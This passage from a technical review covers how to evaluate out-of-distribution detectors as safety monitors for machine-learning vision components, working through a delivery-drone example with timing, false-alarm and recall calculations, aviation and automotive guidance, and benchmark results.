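2. Find the model errors that can cause each hazard. Labelling a crane as sky can cause a collision, while labelling it as a building probably can't.
3. State the time available between the moment the obstacle becomes visible and the last moment at which the drone can still avoid it.
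4. Choose the fallback. Here the drone stops in the air and then lands.
5. List the fallback's own hazards. The drone could land on a road, or another drone close behind could hit it when it brakes.
6. Write the detector's requirement, including what it must detect, how often, by when, in what conditions and with how many false alarms.

If the fallback is more dangerous than the original hazard, the evaluator has to go back to step 4. Ferreira and colleagues note that handing control to a human driver can be hazardous when there is little time to react, and that emergency braking may be unsafe on a motorway. For this reason, Sinha and colleagues want engineers to design the monitor, the planner and the fallback together.

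### How much time the detector has

Suppose the drone flies at v = 10 m/s, brakes at a = 4 m/s² and first sees an obstacle at d = 40 m.

- Stopping distance: v² / (2a) = 100 / 8 = 12.5 m
- Time left before it must brake: (d − v² / (2a)) / v = 27.5 / 10 = 2.75 s

The 2.75 seconds have to cover every delay between taking the image and braking at full force. Suppose the vision model and detector together take 0.3 seconds, the planner takes 0.2 and the motors need 0.4 to reach full braking. The drone flies up to 9 metres during those 0.9 seconds, so the last useful image is taken 21.5 metres from the obstacle. At 10 images a second, the images are one metre apart, and the detector gets at least 18 chances to raise the alarm in time.

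At 15 m/s, only 0.79 seconds would be left, which is less than the 0.9 seconds of delays, so even a perfect detector could not guarantee that the drone stops. The engineers would have to keep the speed below about 14.6 m/s, shorten the delays or fit a sensor with a longer range. This calculation is worth doing before any work on the detector, since it may show that the detector isn't the main problem.

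It also rules out some detectors. The emergency-landing monitor described in the first section took just under five seconds to check one patch of an image. Its designers meant it to check landing zones, where that may be fast enough. But at 10 m/s, this drone would fly almost 50 metres in that time and reach the obstacle before the monitor finished.

The processing limit has to hold for the slowest case as well as the average, because the slowest case may occur when the drone encounters the obstacle. Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers on OOD detection report running times, and that even fewer consider the worst case. An evaluator will usually have to measure the worst-case running time on the drone's own hardware.

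### How many false alarms the system can afford

At 10 images a second, the detector makes 36,000 decisions an hour. A false alarm rate of 5%, a common setting in component-level tests, would produce 1,800 false alarms an hour.

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on the fallback. Suppose one forced landing in 1,000 injures somebody, and the operator accepts at most one injury from false alarms in 100,000 flight hours. The drone can then have at most one false alarm in 100 hours. It processes 3.6 million images in that time, so if errors were independent, the false alarm rate would have to be about 2.8 in 10 million per image, roughly 180,000 times lower than 5%.

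A less disruptive fallback would relax this limit considerably. If the drone could slow down and look again, a false alarm would delay it by only a few seconds, and several an hour might be acceptable. The emergency-landing system can request another zone, so it might still work with a monitor that rejects 10% of safe zones. Improving the fallback may well be easier than reducing a detector's false alarm rate by a factor of 180,000.

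### Why successive images are not independent

Consecutive images are taken a tenth of a second and one metre apart, so they usually show the same glare, wet lens and crane. Whatever causes a false alarm in one image is likely to be there in the next.

One way to reduce false alarms is to act only after several alarms in a row. The table shows what this would achieve for two imaginary detectors that both have a false alarm rate of 5% per image. The first detector's errors are independent, so a false alarm on one image doesn't change the chance of one on the next. The second detector's errors are correlated, and each false alarm has a 90% chance of being followed by another, so runs of false alarms last ten images on average. The table counts each unbroken run once, so the first figure is slightly below 1,800.

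| Alarms required in a row | False alarms per hour, independent errors | False alarms per hour, correlated errors | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,710 | 180 | none |
| 3 | 4.3 | 146 | 0.2 s |
| 6 | 0.0005 (one in about 1,900 hours) | 106 | 0.5 s |

Requiring six alarms in a row brings false alarms below one in 100 hours if errors are independent, but removes fewer than half of them if errors are correlated. To reach one in 100 hours, the second detector would need 94 alarms in a row, which would add a delay of 9.3 seconds. The drone would fly 93 metres in that time, and the obstacle is only 40 metres away.

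Waiting for several alarms helps the system ignore isolated errors, such as one corrupted image, but it delays the response and causes the system to miss some real dangers. Suppose a detector raises an alarm on 80% of the images of an obstacle, independently each time. Over 18 images, it is almost certain to raise at least one alarm, but there is a 23% chance that it never raises six in a row. Allowing gaps, for example by requiring six alarms in the last ten images, would reduce these misses but let through more false alarms.

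Correlation affects missed cases even more. If a detector misses an obstacle in half of the images and the misses are independent, it misses the obstacle in all 18 images only once in about 262,000 approaches. If it always misses certain obstacles and catches the others, it can have the same recall per image and still miss the obstacle in half of the approaches. The requirement should therefore be set per approach rather than per image. Testers also need recordings of complete approaches instead of a shuffled set of photographs.

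Suppose the vision model fails to see an obstacle in the drone's path once in 1,000 flight hours, and the operator accepts one resulting collision in 100,000 hours. The detector must then catch 99% of those approaches. With the earlier figures, the full requirement for flights at up to 10 m/s, in the conditions the specification allows, would be:

- The monitor triggers the fallback on at least 99% of approaches to obstacles that the vision model has missed.
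- It does so using images taken at least 21.5 metres from the obstacle.
- The vision model and detector together never take longer than 0.3 seconds per image.
- The monitor causes no more than one unnecessary landing in 100 flight hours.

The 99% applies only to obstacles that the vision model has missed. A detector that relies on the model's internal features may do worse on these than on obstacles in general.

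### Detection across the safety lifecycle

Hodge and colleagues place detection within the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by documents and test results, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers start from the safety requirements for the whole system and work out how each machine-learning component could contribute to a hazard. That gives each component its own requirements. The review sorts published detection methods by the stage of development at which they can help:

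| Stage | What detection can contribute |
|---|---|
| System specification | No detector runs yet, but engineers define the operating domain, the detector's requirements and the response to an alarm |
| Data management | Finding gaps in the data, wrong labels and unintended differences between training and test sets |
| Model learning and verification | Finding inputs on which the model is weak, and helping to decide whether the software is ready for release |
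| Operation | Raising alarms on single inputs, noticing gradual change and finding new situations for later training |

Different uses of out-of-distribution detectors need different evidence. A method that finds wrong labels can run overnight and leave the final judgment to a person. During operation, some changes are sudden, such as a lighting failure in a robot's warehouse, while others are slow, such as plants growing around an agricultural robot. A detector that looks at single images may never raise an alarm about the plants, because each day's images look much like those of the day before. To detect slow change, engineers have to compare many recent inputs with the original training data.

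If this kind of alarm comes from a permanent change in the surroundings, such as a new road layout, retraining the model isn't enough. Hodge and colleagues want engineers to also return to the specification and update the operating domain and the safety case.

They also want the requirement to be measurable from the start. A specification should require a false positive rate of X% at a true positive rate of Y%, rather than "a robust OOD detector". This is a clear improvement, but the drone example shows that two percentages aren't enough. The requirement also needs a deadline, a limit on processing time and a statement of whether the percentages refer to images, approaches or hours.

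Hodge and colleagues themselves warn against treating such figures as a measure of safety, and criticise papers that use a detector's recall or accuracy to judge how safely the system will operate. A system that works correctly 99% of the time can still cause serious hazards in the remaining 1%. For a safety-critical system, they consider a low number of missed cases more important than a high AUROC, although too many false alarms would slow the system and make its operators distrust it.

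### What official guidance asks for

In aviation, the main guidance is the second issue of a concept paper on machine learning, published in June 2024 by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2024). EASA describes the paper as a first set of objectives rather than definitive guidance. It covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and leaves more independent systems to later guidance. A delivery drone flying without close supervision would probably fall outside its scope, but the method is still useful.

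EASA keeps the normal order of an aviation safety assessment. The applicant identifies the hazards, sets safety objectives that require failures with more severe effects to be less likely, and designs an architecture to meet them. For machine learning, EASA adds an analysis of what happens when inputs fall outside the specified domain, along with work on sources of uncertainty and the ways the model can fail.

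The concept paper distinguishes between two domains. The operational domain (OD) belongs to the whole AI-based system. The operational design domain (ODD) belongs to the part that contains the machine-learning model. EASA expects applicants to need one or more of the following:

- monitoring that detects when an input is outside either domain
- functions that maintain the intended behaviour when an input is outside the ODD
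- functions that keep operation safe when an input is outside the OD

Suppose a drone's specification allows night flights, but its vision model works only by day. At nightfall, the input leaves the model's ODD while the drone remains within its OD. The drone should continue its job by other means, perhaps with a thermal camera. If it then flies into fog thicker than the specification allows, it also leaves the OD. EASA accepts that the system can't perform its intended function there, and expects monitoring, alerts and procedures to keep it safe. The same detector could therefore need to trigger a different response, and meet a different limit on false alarms, at each boundary.

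EASA says that monitoring the boundaries of the domain can be fairly simple when the input is a few values, but much harder for images, video or language. For these inputs, it suggests that applicants could consider an out-of-distribution detector. Its passage on inputs outside the domain doesn't specify a minimum recall, maximum false alarm rate or response time for the detector.

EASA does, however, require figures that feed into the safety assessment. Engineers normally calculate failure probabilities only for aviation hardware and rely on disciplined development for conventional software. For machine learning, EASA wants metrics from which the applicant can estimate the probability of each failure relevant to safety. The applicant has to choose those metrics and show that the risk is no higher than with an equivalent traditional system. A single recall target for every monitor would make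 little sense, because the drone's monitor needed 99% recall only under particular assumptions about the vision model and the acceptable number of collisions.

For aircraft systems, EASA will also initially accept only applications whose machine-learning parts do not need assurance level A or B, the two most demanding. Adding a good detector does not by itself remove this restriction. EASA gives limited operational experience as one reason for it and says it will revisit the limit later.

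EASA later proposed more formal rules, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the public consultation was to last three months and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026.

ISO 21448 covers hazards in road vehicles that arise when a function has no fault but is not good enough for the situation, such as when a camera system misses a pedestrian in low sun. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. Ferreira and colleagues describe a risk analysis by De Gelder and colleagues that follows a draft of ISO 21448 and the older ISO 26262. It divides risk into exposure, severity and controllability, and expresses the result as an expected number of injuries that can be compared with crash statistics.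 An evaluator can apply the same division to a detector by estimating how often the vehicle meets a given situation, how much harm an undetected error would do, and whether an alarm would leave enough time to avoid that harm.

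## Testing the detector on its own

Researchers usually compare OOD detectors with component-level tests, which a tester can run long before a drone is ready to fly. The model is normally an image classifier, and the detector should reject pictures of anything outside the classifier's classes.

### The standard protocol

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Train a classifier on one dataset, such as the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10.
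2. Use other images from the same dataset as the in-distribution test set.
3. Choose another set of images to count as OOD.
4. Run the detector on both sets and record a score for every image.
5. Calculate the AUROC, and the false alarm rate at the threshold that gives 95% recall.

The training dataset determines which classes count as familiar, while the variety the detector has to accept without flagging depends on the in-distribution test images. If those images are all sharp daylight photographs, the test doesn't measure false alarms in fog.

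The choice of OOD images matters most. Taking them from another dataset is quick and gives a large test, but two datasets often differ in ways unrelated to what the images show. Zhang and colleagues left out two older test sets because obvious artifacts in the images made detection trivial. A tester can instead hold back some classes, for example by training on six of CIFAR-10's ten classes and using the other four as OOD. The images then share a source, so the detector can't rely on differences in image quality, but most real applications have many more than six classes.

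Testers can also add blur, fog or sensor noise to ordinary images, once they have decided whether the detector should reject such changes.

Ferreira and colleagues want the test set for a drone's detector to cover every threat judged likely in the drone's safety analysis, since a detector may catch one kind and miss another. Their list includes new objects, bad weather, shifted pixels from a faulty sensor, familiar things in unusual states (such as an overturned truck), and deliberate tricks (such as black lines painted on a road). Testers should score each kind separately, because good results on many easy images can otherwise hide a failure on a few hard ones.

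### What OpenOOD v1.5 standardised

When Zhang and colleagues charted more than 100 recent papers, they found no consistent pairing of training sets with test sets. OpenOOD v1.5 fixes the pairings. Two of its four standard benchmarks look like this:

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar images for testing | 9,000 | 45,000 |
| Familiar images for tuning | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Near-OOD test sets | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | SSB-hard, NINCO |
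| Far-OOD test sets | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| OOD images for tuning | 1,000 from Tiny ImageNet | 1,763 from OpenImage-O |

Near-OOD images resemble the in-distribution images. For CIFAR-10, they show other everyday objects, while the far-OOD sets contain digits, textures and scenes. ImageNet-1K has 1,000 varied classes, which makes similarity hard to define, so Zhang and colleagues grouped its test sets by how difficult they were for existing detectors.

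The benchmark also separates tuning from testing. Many detectors have adjustable settings, and earlier researchers often chose the values that worked best on the test images. OpenOOD v1.5 provides separate images for tuning, with different OOD classes from those in the test. It also keeps the test classes out of the outliers that some methods train on. In the first version of OpenOOD, the training outliers shared classes with the test outliers, so a detector could learn to recognise the test classes. The separation is weaker for ImageNet-1K, where the tuning images come from the same collection as one of the test sets.

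A "full-spectrum" version of the test adds images that look different but still count as familiar. These include corrupted photographs (15 kinds of corruption at five strengths), pictures in other styles, and a newer collection of images from the same classes. On the near-OOD sets for ImageNet-1K, these additions lowered the AUROC of most detectors by more than 10 percentage points. This version is more relevant to a drone that must keep flying in light fog.

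### Results from 2023 to 2026

Zhang and colleagues compared about 40 methods and found that none was best on every dataset. ASH, which removes much of the network's internal activity before calculating the score, had the highest AUROC among detectors added to a standard ImageNet-1K classifier, at 78.2% on near-OOD images and 95.7% on far-OOD images. On CIFAR-10's near-OOD images, it scored 75.3%, against 88.0% for the simple top-probability baseline. KNN, which measures the distance to the nearest training images in feature space, did better on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet-1K, scoring 90.6% and 71.1% on their near-OOD images.

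*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent comparison of 21 detectors on 15 OOD sets. The table gives some of its results for EVA02-L, the most accurate of its eight classifiers. It treats familiar images as positive, as Karmacharya and colleagues do, so its FPR@95 is a miss rate.

| OOD set | Missed at 5% false alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2% | 99.8% |
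| OpenImage-O | 5.8% | 98.8% |
| NINCO | 16.9% | 96.7% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% | 96.2% |
| SSB-hard | 33.1% | 92.7% |
| IN1k-OOD | 48.2% | 83.3% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | 84.2% |

The last row is their own test set of 655 images, which all come from ImageNet's validation set but show none of its 1,000 classes.

These figures are optimistic because each is the score of the best of 21 detectors, chosen using the same test set that produced the score. Seven different detectors ranked first on at least one set, so a tester who had to commit to a single detector would get worse results. EVA02-L's training data also included ImageNet-21k, the larger collection that supplied the images for SSB-hard and ImageNet-OOD, so it probably contained labelled examples of many classes that these tests treat as new.

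Rozumnyi and colleagues also tried vision-language models, which compare an image with written class names. Without any extra names, the models missed 77.8% of the Fi-ImageNet-1k images on average. A language model then produced names for similar things outside the 1,000 classes, which lowered the average to 58.6%. Given the exact names of the OOD objects, the models missed only 13.8%. No real detector would have that list, but the result suggests that the models' features already distinguish most of these objects.

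### What to look for in a detector

A detector has to separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs well for every kind of shift that matters. An average can hide poor performance on one kind of shift. For example, AUROCs of 99%, 99%, 99% and 63% on four test sets average 90%, but if the last set consists of foggy images, the detector may be useless for a drone. Reports should therefore give the worst result as well as the average.

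The detector should also be tested on shifts that nobody used for tuning. Zhang and colleagues show why with outlier exposure, a method that trains the classifier on examples of OOD images. For CIFAR-100, it had the best near-OOD AUROC, 88.3%, when one of the test sets resembled the training outliers. On the far-OOD sets, its AUROC was 81.4%, lower than that of several methods that had never trained on outliers.

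Running time matters too. Zhang and colleagues found that some methods took orders of magnitude longer than others on a graphics processor. Memory can also be a limit. KNN has to store features from the training images, and storing 2,048 four-byte values for each of 1.2 million images takes almost 10 GB.

### Familiar objects in the OOD set

OOD images that contain familiar objects, like those in the benchmark that *Decodable but Not Detectable* corrected, can make a detector look worse than it is. Let c be the share of such images, m the detector's miss rate on genuine OOD images and a its false alarm rate. If the detector treats the mislabelled images like other familiar ones, the measured miss rate is

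- (1 − c)·m + c·(1 − a)

If c = 20%, m = 12% and a = 5% (invented figures), the measured rate is 28.6%, and more than half of the apparent misses are correct decisions.

*In or Out?* (2023), by Bitterwolf, Mueller and Hein, found such images in popular OOD sets for ImageNet and concluded that many detectors work better than researchers had thought. It introduced NINCO as a replacement. According to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), NINCO has 5,879 images from 64 classes, each checked by hand. Rozumnyi and colleagues also pooled the cleaned parts of 11 older sets. The best detector missed 12.2% of the pooled images, compared with an average of about 23% for the best results on the 11 full sets. The pool doesn't weight the sets equally, so contamination may not explain the whole difference.

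The in-distribution set can contain errors as well. An earlier project, ReImageNet, relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and left 2,597 without a class. Rozumnyi and colleagues had two annotators examine each one independently, and a third joined them to settle disagreements. They found that 962 images contained one of the 1,000 classes, and they could not settle another 980. The remaining 655 became Fi-ImageNet-1k.

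Those 655 images make up 1.3% of the validation set. If they stay in the test as familiar images, a perfect detector gets a false alarm rate of 1.3%, a quarter of the usual 5% allowance. The best detector for EVA02-L rejects about a third of them, so the effect on current results is closer to half a percentage point.

Testers can estimate contamination by checking a random sample from each set. If 200 randomly chosen OOD images include no familiar objects, the contamination rate is probably below 1.5%. Checking only the images that the detector seems to get wrong is less work, but it biases the result because every correction improves the detector's score.

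### Rankings that change between training runs

Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, varied details that research papers often leave out. In one experiment, they trained the same network on CIFAR-10 ten times, changing only the random seed, which determines the network's starting values. The network's accuracy hardly changed. They then tested seven detectors on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The AUROC of KNN differed by 50 percentage points between its best and worst runs, and its rank among the seven detectors ranged from first to last.

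The table shows the effects of this and other changes on the same pair of datasets.

| What changed | Classifier accuracy | Largest spread in AUROC for any detector |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed, 10 runs | 92.7%, standard deviation 0.3 points | 50.0 points |
| Public version of the network's code, 3 versions | 92.9% to 94.5% | 18.9 points |
| Division into training and test images, 10 runs | 94.4%, standard deviation 0.2 points | 16.0 points |
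| Selection of 10,000 OOD images, 100 draws | no retraining | 1.0 point |

By comparison, in an earlier benchmark that Szyc and colleagues cite, the best detector beat the second-best by 0.1 to 2.5 points.

They attribute this to training, which can produce the same answers from quite different internal features. A classifier only has to put each image on the right side of a boundary, while a feature-based detector depends on the exact positions of the training images in feature space. In the seed experiment, the detectors modeled each class from 5,000 images in about 2,000 dimensions. The top-probability baseline, which uses only the classifier's output, varied by 3.3 points. But when Szyc and colleagues trained a text classifier with eight seeds, the baseline's AUROC varied by almost 36 points, even though the classifier's accuracy stayed at about 97.5%.

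Zhang and colleagues found much less variation. Over three training runs on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of KNN's AUROC on far-OOD images was 0.14 points. They used a much smaller network and averaged the results over four test sets, both of which would reduce the variation. Three runs might also miss an occasional bad one. The 50-point spread therefore shows how much results can vary, but it may not be typical.

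For a deployed system, this instability matters mainly when developers retrain the model. A drone flies with one fixed set of weights, so a test of those weights is valid even if another seed would have produced a different result. After retraining, the tester has to repeat the test, even if the new model is just as accurate.

### Rankings that change with the network

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026) compared detectors on two kinds of network. They trained the first from scratch. It was VGG-13, a convolutional network, which applies small filters across the image. The second was a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates them to one another. They started with a version pre-trained on a large collection and fine-tuned it for each task.

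The researchers ranked the detectors within each combination of dataset and training method, then used statistical tests to find the top group, meaning the detectors they could not distinguish from the best. With VGG-13, scores based on the classifier's raw outputs were in the top group for OOD images close to the training data. For more distant images and larger numbers of classes, the best methods were those that measure the distance to a decision boundary or the similarity to a typical member of a class. With the transformer, the most consistent methods were GradNorm, which uses the size of the network's gradients, and a method that measures how well a simplified description can reproduce an image's features.

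The study links these differences to the shape of the feature space. When VGG-13 learned many classes, the features of each class clustered tightly around their average, which makes distance from the average informative. The transformer's features clustered less tightly.

Since the two networks differ in both pre-training and design, the comparison can't show which matters. Zhang and colleagues used three ImageNet classifiers that were all trained on the same images. ASH and ReAct were the two best detectors on the convolutional network but did much worse on the transformers, while a variant of the Mahalanobis distance did much better on the transformers. Design therefore seems to matter even when the pre-training data is the same.

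Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used measures that combine the detector's ranking of inputs with the classifier's mistakes, so their numbers aren't comparable with AUROCs. Their advice still applies to choosing a detector. An evaluator can use a published ranking to make a shortlist, but has to run the final comparison on the system's own network.

### What the AUROC leaves out

The AUROC covers every threshold, so it can hide large differences at the one in use. In Rozumnyi and colleagues' results, IN1k-OOD and Fi-ImageNet-1k appear about equally difficult by AUROC, with best scores of 83.3% and 84.2%. But at a false alarm rate of 5%, the best detectors missed 48.2% of IN1k-OOD and 65.0% of Fi-ImageNet-1k.

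The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on the distance between them. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) consider this a problem because a detector with a narrow gap between familiar and OOD scores needs a very precise threshold. A small change in conditions could move many scores across the threshold.

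They propose the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). With all scores between 0 and 1, the tester plots the false alarm rate and the miss rate against the threshold and calculates the area under each curve. The AUTC is the average of the two areas:

- AUTC = (area under false alarm curve + area under miss curve) / 2

A lower AUTC is better. A detector that gives every familiar input a score of 0 and every OOD input a score of 1 has an AUTC of 0, and random scores give an AUTC of 0.5.

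To illustrate the measure, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues drew score distributions for two imaginary models, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and SVHN as the OOD set:

| | AUROC (higher is better) | AUTC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 99.0% | 27.1% |
| Model B | 98.5% | 20.9% |

Model A orders the images slightly better, but model B leaves more space between the two groups, so the AUTC reverses the ranking.

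The formula has a simpler form. The area under the false alarm curve equals the average score of the familiar inputs, and the area under the miss curve equals one minus the average score of the OOD inputs. Therefore

- AUTC = (1 + average familiar score − average OOD score) / 2

The two groups' average scores differ by 0.46 for model A and 0.58 for model B. The AUTC depends only on this difference, so it can't measure how much the groups overlap.

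The AUTC also depends on the scale of the scores, as Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose two familiar images score 0.50 and 0.52, and two OOD images score 0.54 and 0.56. The AUROC is 100% and the AUTC is 48%. Stretching the scale so that 0.50 becomes 0 and 0.56 becomes 1 lowers the AUTC to about 17%, but the detector makes the same decisions if we stretch the threshold in the same way. The gap between scores is useful only when compared with how much scores vary under normal conditions.

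Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also compared two real detectors trained on CIFAR-10. ODIN uses the top probability after slightly altering the image and softening the model's confidence. SNGP changes the network so that its features preserve the distances between inputs. The last two columns use one threshold per detector, set to reject 5% of familiar images.

| OOD set | AUROC, ODIN | AUROC, SNGP | AUTC, ODIN | AUTC, SNGP | Missed, ODIN | Missed, SNGP |
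|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 99.1% | 97.4% | 33.6% | 26.4% | 4.3% | 14.1% |
| LSUN | 97.9% | 99.1% | 35.2% | 16.1% | 11.4% | 5.0% |
| SVHN | 89.9% | 99.1% | 40.4% | 18.3% | 50.9% | 5.0% |

On Tiny ImageNet, the AUTC again reverses the order, but SNGP misses over three times as many images at this threshold. A tester who relied on the AUTC alone would choose the worse detector for that dataset at that threshold. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend reporting the AUTC together with results at a fixed threshold, and the fixed-threshold results are more useful.

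### Choosing the threshold from normal data

To measure the usual false alarm rate at 95% recall, testers set the threshold using the OOD test images themselves, so it changes from one OOD set to the next. But a drone has only one threshold, which must be set without a sample of what the drone will meet. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues therefore want testers to set the threshold on familiar data, or on a separate OOD set that isn't used in the final test, and keep it for every test set.

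With familiar data, the procedure is short:

1. Set aside normal images that developers have not used for training and that will not be in the final test. For a drone, set aside whole flights, because images from one flight are too similar to divide between sets.
2. Decide on an acceptable false alarm rate, based on the system's requirements.
3. Score the images and sort the scores from highest to lowest.
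4. Put the threshold at the score that gives the chosen rate. With 1,000 images and a rate of 5%, this is the 50th highest score.
5. Keep the threshold fixed and measure false alarms on fresh normal images and misses on each OOD set.

Training images are unsuitable for setting the threshold because the model has already adapted to them. The detector tends to score them as more familiar than new images, which makes the threshold too low and produces extra false alarms in use. The held-out images need to include every normal condition the detector should accept, such as light fog.

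The 50th highest score gives a false alarm rate of 5% on average, but the held-out images are only a sample. With 1,000 independent images, the true rate probably lies between 3.7% and 6.4%. A tester who needs 95% confidence that it is no higher than 5% should use the 39th highest score instead. To confirm the drone's much lower limit of 2.8 false alarms in 10 million images, a tester would need nearly 11 million independent images without one false alarm.

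A separate OOD set can lead to a very different threshold. When Humblot-Renaux and colleagues chose ODIN's threshold to balance misses and false alarms on CIFAR-100, its miss rate on SVHN fell from 51% to 17%, but its false alarm rate rose from 5% to almost 20%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how serious a false alarm is for the system.

### Reporting the uncertainty

A miss rate p measured on n independent OOD images has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For the 65.0% miss rate on Fi-ImageNet-1k's 655 images, this is about 1.9 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 69%. To check that small test sets give reasonable estimates, Rozumnyi and colleagues drew 1,000 random subsets of 655 images from each of the larger sets. The average over the subsets was within 0.13 points of the result on the full set.

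This interval accounts only for the selection of OOD images, with one trained network and one threshold. A general claim about a detection method must also account for variation between training runs, and Szyc and colleagues recommend calculating confidence intervals from several runs. In their ten-seed experiment, KNN's average AUROC was 76.8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 66% to 87%, while the top-probability baseline averaged 85.8%, with an interval of about 85% to 87%. With only three runs and the same standard deviation, the interval would be more than three times as wide, so testers should also report each run's result.

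To compare two detectors on the same images, a tester should look at the images on which they disagree. If, among 1,000 OOD images, detector A catches 40 that B misses and B catches 20 that A misses, A's recall is 2 points higher, with a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 3.5 points. Video frames are not independent, so the tester should resample whole flights to calculate the interval.

### Where component-level testing works well

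At 20 milliseconds per image, scoring 50,000 images takes about 17 minutes and requires no flights. The tester can run the same images again after every change to the model or the detector. When only the detector changes, any difference in the results comes from the detector. In a flight test, it could also come from the wind, the planner or the route.

These tests can also expose serious faults early. Szyc and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 classifier with MixUp, a common technique that blends pairs of images. The classifier's accuracy was 89.4%, but a detector based on its energy score had an AUROC of only 29.1% on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. The detector usually gave house numbers lower OOD scores than CIFAR-10 images. With the same classifier, the top-probability baseline had an AUROC of 88.6%. *In or Out?* found that many combinations of detector and classifier fail even very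 simple checks, which the paper calls unit tests. A developer can run such checks automatically whenever the model is retrained and keep the scores for later analysis, for example to relabel the same images by whether the model got them wrong.

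## Scoring the detector against the model's errors

To apply the out-of-model-scope definition, a tester keeps the images and detector scores from a component-level test, but labels an input as one the detector should reject when the model gets it wrong, whichever dataset it came from. This can reverse the conclusion about whether a detector works well.

### The same inputs with new labels

Suppose a test set contains 9,000 familiar inputs, of which the model gets 450 wrong, and 1,000 inputs shifted by, for instance, fog, of which it gets 300 wrong. A perfect OOD detector rejects exactly the 1,000 shifted inputs. It therefore catches 300 of the model's 750 errors, a recall of 0.40, but also discards 700 correct answers, so its precision is 0.30. It misses all 450 errors on familiar inputs.

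This is still better than chance, since rejecting 1,000 inputs at random would catch about 75 errors. But a detector that is poor at recognising shifted inputs can catch more errors. For example, a detector that relies on the model's confidence might also reject 1,000 inputs, 400 shifted and 600 familiar, and the model might have been wrong on 500 of those 1,000 inputs.

| | Perfect OOD detector | Confidence-based detector |
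|---|---|---|
| Recall of shifted inputs | 100% | 40% |
| Recall of model errors | 40% | 67% |
| Rejections that stop an error | 30% | 50% |
| Errors among accepted inputs | 5.0% | 2.8% |

Without any monitor, 7.5% of the model's answers would be wrong.

Let π be the share of inputs that are OOD, e_O the model's error rate on them and e_I its error rate on familiar inputs. For a perfect OOD detector, scored against errors:

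- recall = π·e_O / (π·e_O + (1 − π)·e_I)
- precision = e_O

Precision depends only on the model's error rate on shifted inputs, but recall also depends on how common those inputs are. If shifted inputs made up 1% of the inputs instead of 10%, with the same error rates, the perfect OOD detector would catch only 6% of the errors.

### Six monitors on 27 OOD sets

Guérin and colleagues checked how much the choice of scoring matters on real images. They used three familiar datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in 100 classes) and the SVHN house numbers. They paired each with nine OOD sets:

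- three sets of images from new classes, such as house numbers for a classifier of animals and vehicles
- three altered copies of the familiar test images, which were brightened, blurred or pixelated
- three sets of adversarial images, made with standard attacks called FGSM, DeepFool and PGD

That makes 27 OOD sets. With two network architectures, DenseNet and ResNet, there were 54 tests.

The comparison covered six monitors. Two of them, the Mahalanobis distance and Outside-the-Box, used the network's internal features. Outside-the-Box draws boxes around the features of the training images and rejects any input whose features fall outside them. The other four used the network's outputs: the top-probability baseline, the energy score (which combines all the raw outputs), and a version of each with ReAct, which caps unusually large feature values before the network calculates its outputs.

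Before testing the real monitors, the team simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the dataset labels as its decisions. On new classes, its median recall of model errors was below 0.93. Every new-class image is a model error, so precision was always 1 and the errors it missed were all on familiar images. On altered and adversarial images, recall was even lower, and precision dropped considerably because the model classified many of those images correctly.

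The brightened images show how such numbers arise. The CIFAR-10 classifier described earlier was right on 93.7% of the original images and 55.2% of those brightened by a factor of 3. With 10,000 of each, it makes 630 errors on the originals and 4,480 on the brightened copies. A perfect OOD detector rejects all the copies and none of the originals, so it catches 88% of the errors, and 45% of the images it rejects are ones the classifier got wrong. But half of the images in this test are shifted. The share would usually be much smaller in deployment, and recall would be much lower too. Figures like 0.93 therefore probably overstate how well OOD detection would do there.

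Guérin and colleagues then compared every pair of real monitors across the 54 tests, using a statistical test for paired results. Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall when monitors were scored against model errors, but not when they were scored against the OOD labels. The benefit of adding ReAct was also easier to see with error scoring. Guérin and colleagues conclude that OOD tests are not a reliable way to choose a monitor for catching errors.

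The experiments have several limits. All the familiar datasets consist of small images, far simpler than what a drone's camera records. For every monitor that needs a threshold, the team chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall). Finding that threshold requires the test labels, so a deployed monitor would do worse. The best F1 threshold also depends on how many inputs are bad, and these test sets contained far more bad inputs than an ordinary flight would.

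The 54 tests are also less independent than they look, because they involve only six trained networks. Szyc and colleagues saw one detector move from first to last place when only the random seed changed, so the exact order of the six monitors may not hold for other networks. The simulated perfect detector's results are stronger evidence, because its failures depend only on where the model makes its errors.

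### Fitting the monitor on correct answers only

Error scoring also suggests fitting a monitor only to the training images the model gets right. Developers usually fit it to all of them, as examples of what to accept, including some the model gets wrong. A monitor meant to catch errors shouldn't learn to accept those images.

Outside-the-Box is especially sensitive to this because the most extreme training images set the edges of each box, so a few bad examples can matter even among 50,000 images. Suppose one feature lies between 2 and 5 for every correctly classified cat, and one misclassified cat has a value of 9. Including that cat stretches the box to 9, so the monitor would accept a strange input with a value of 7.

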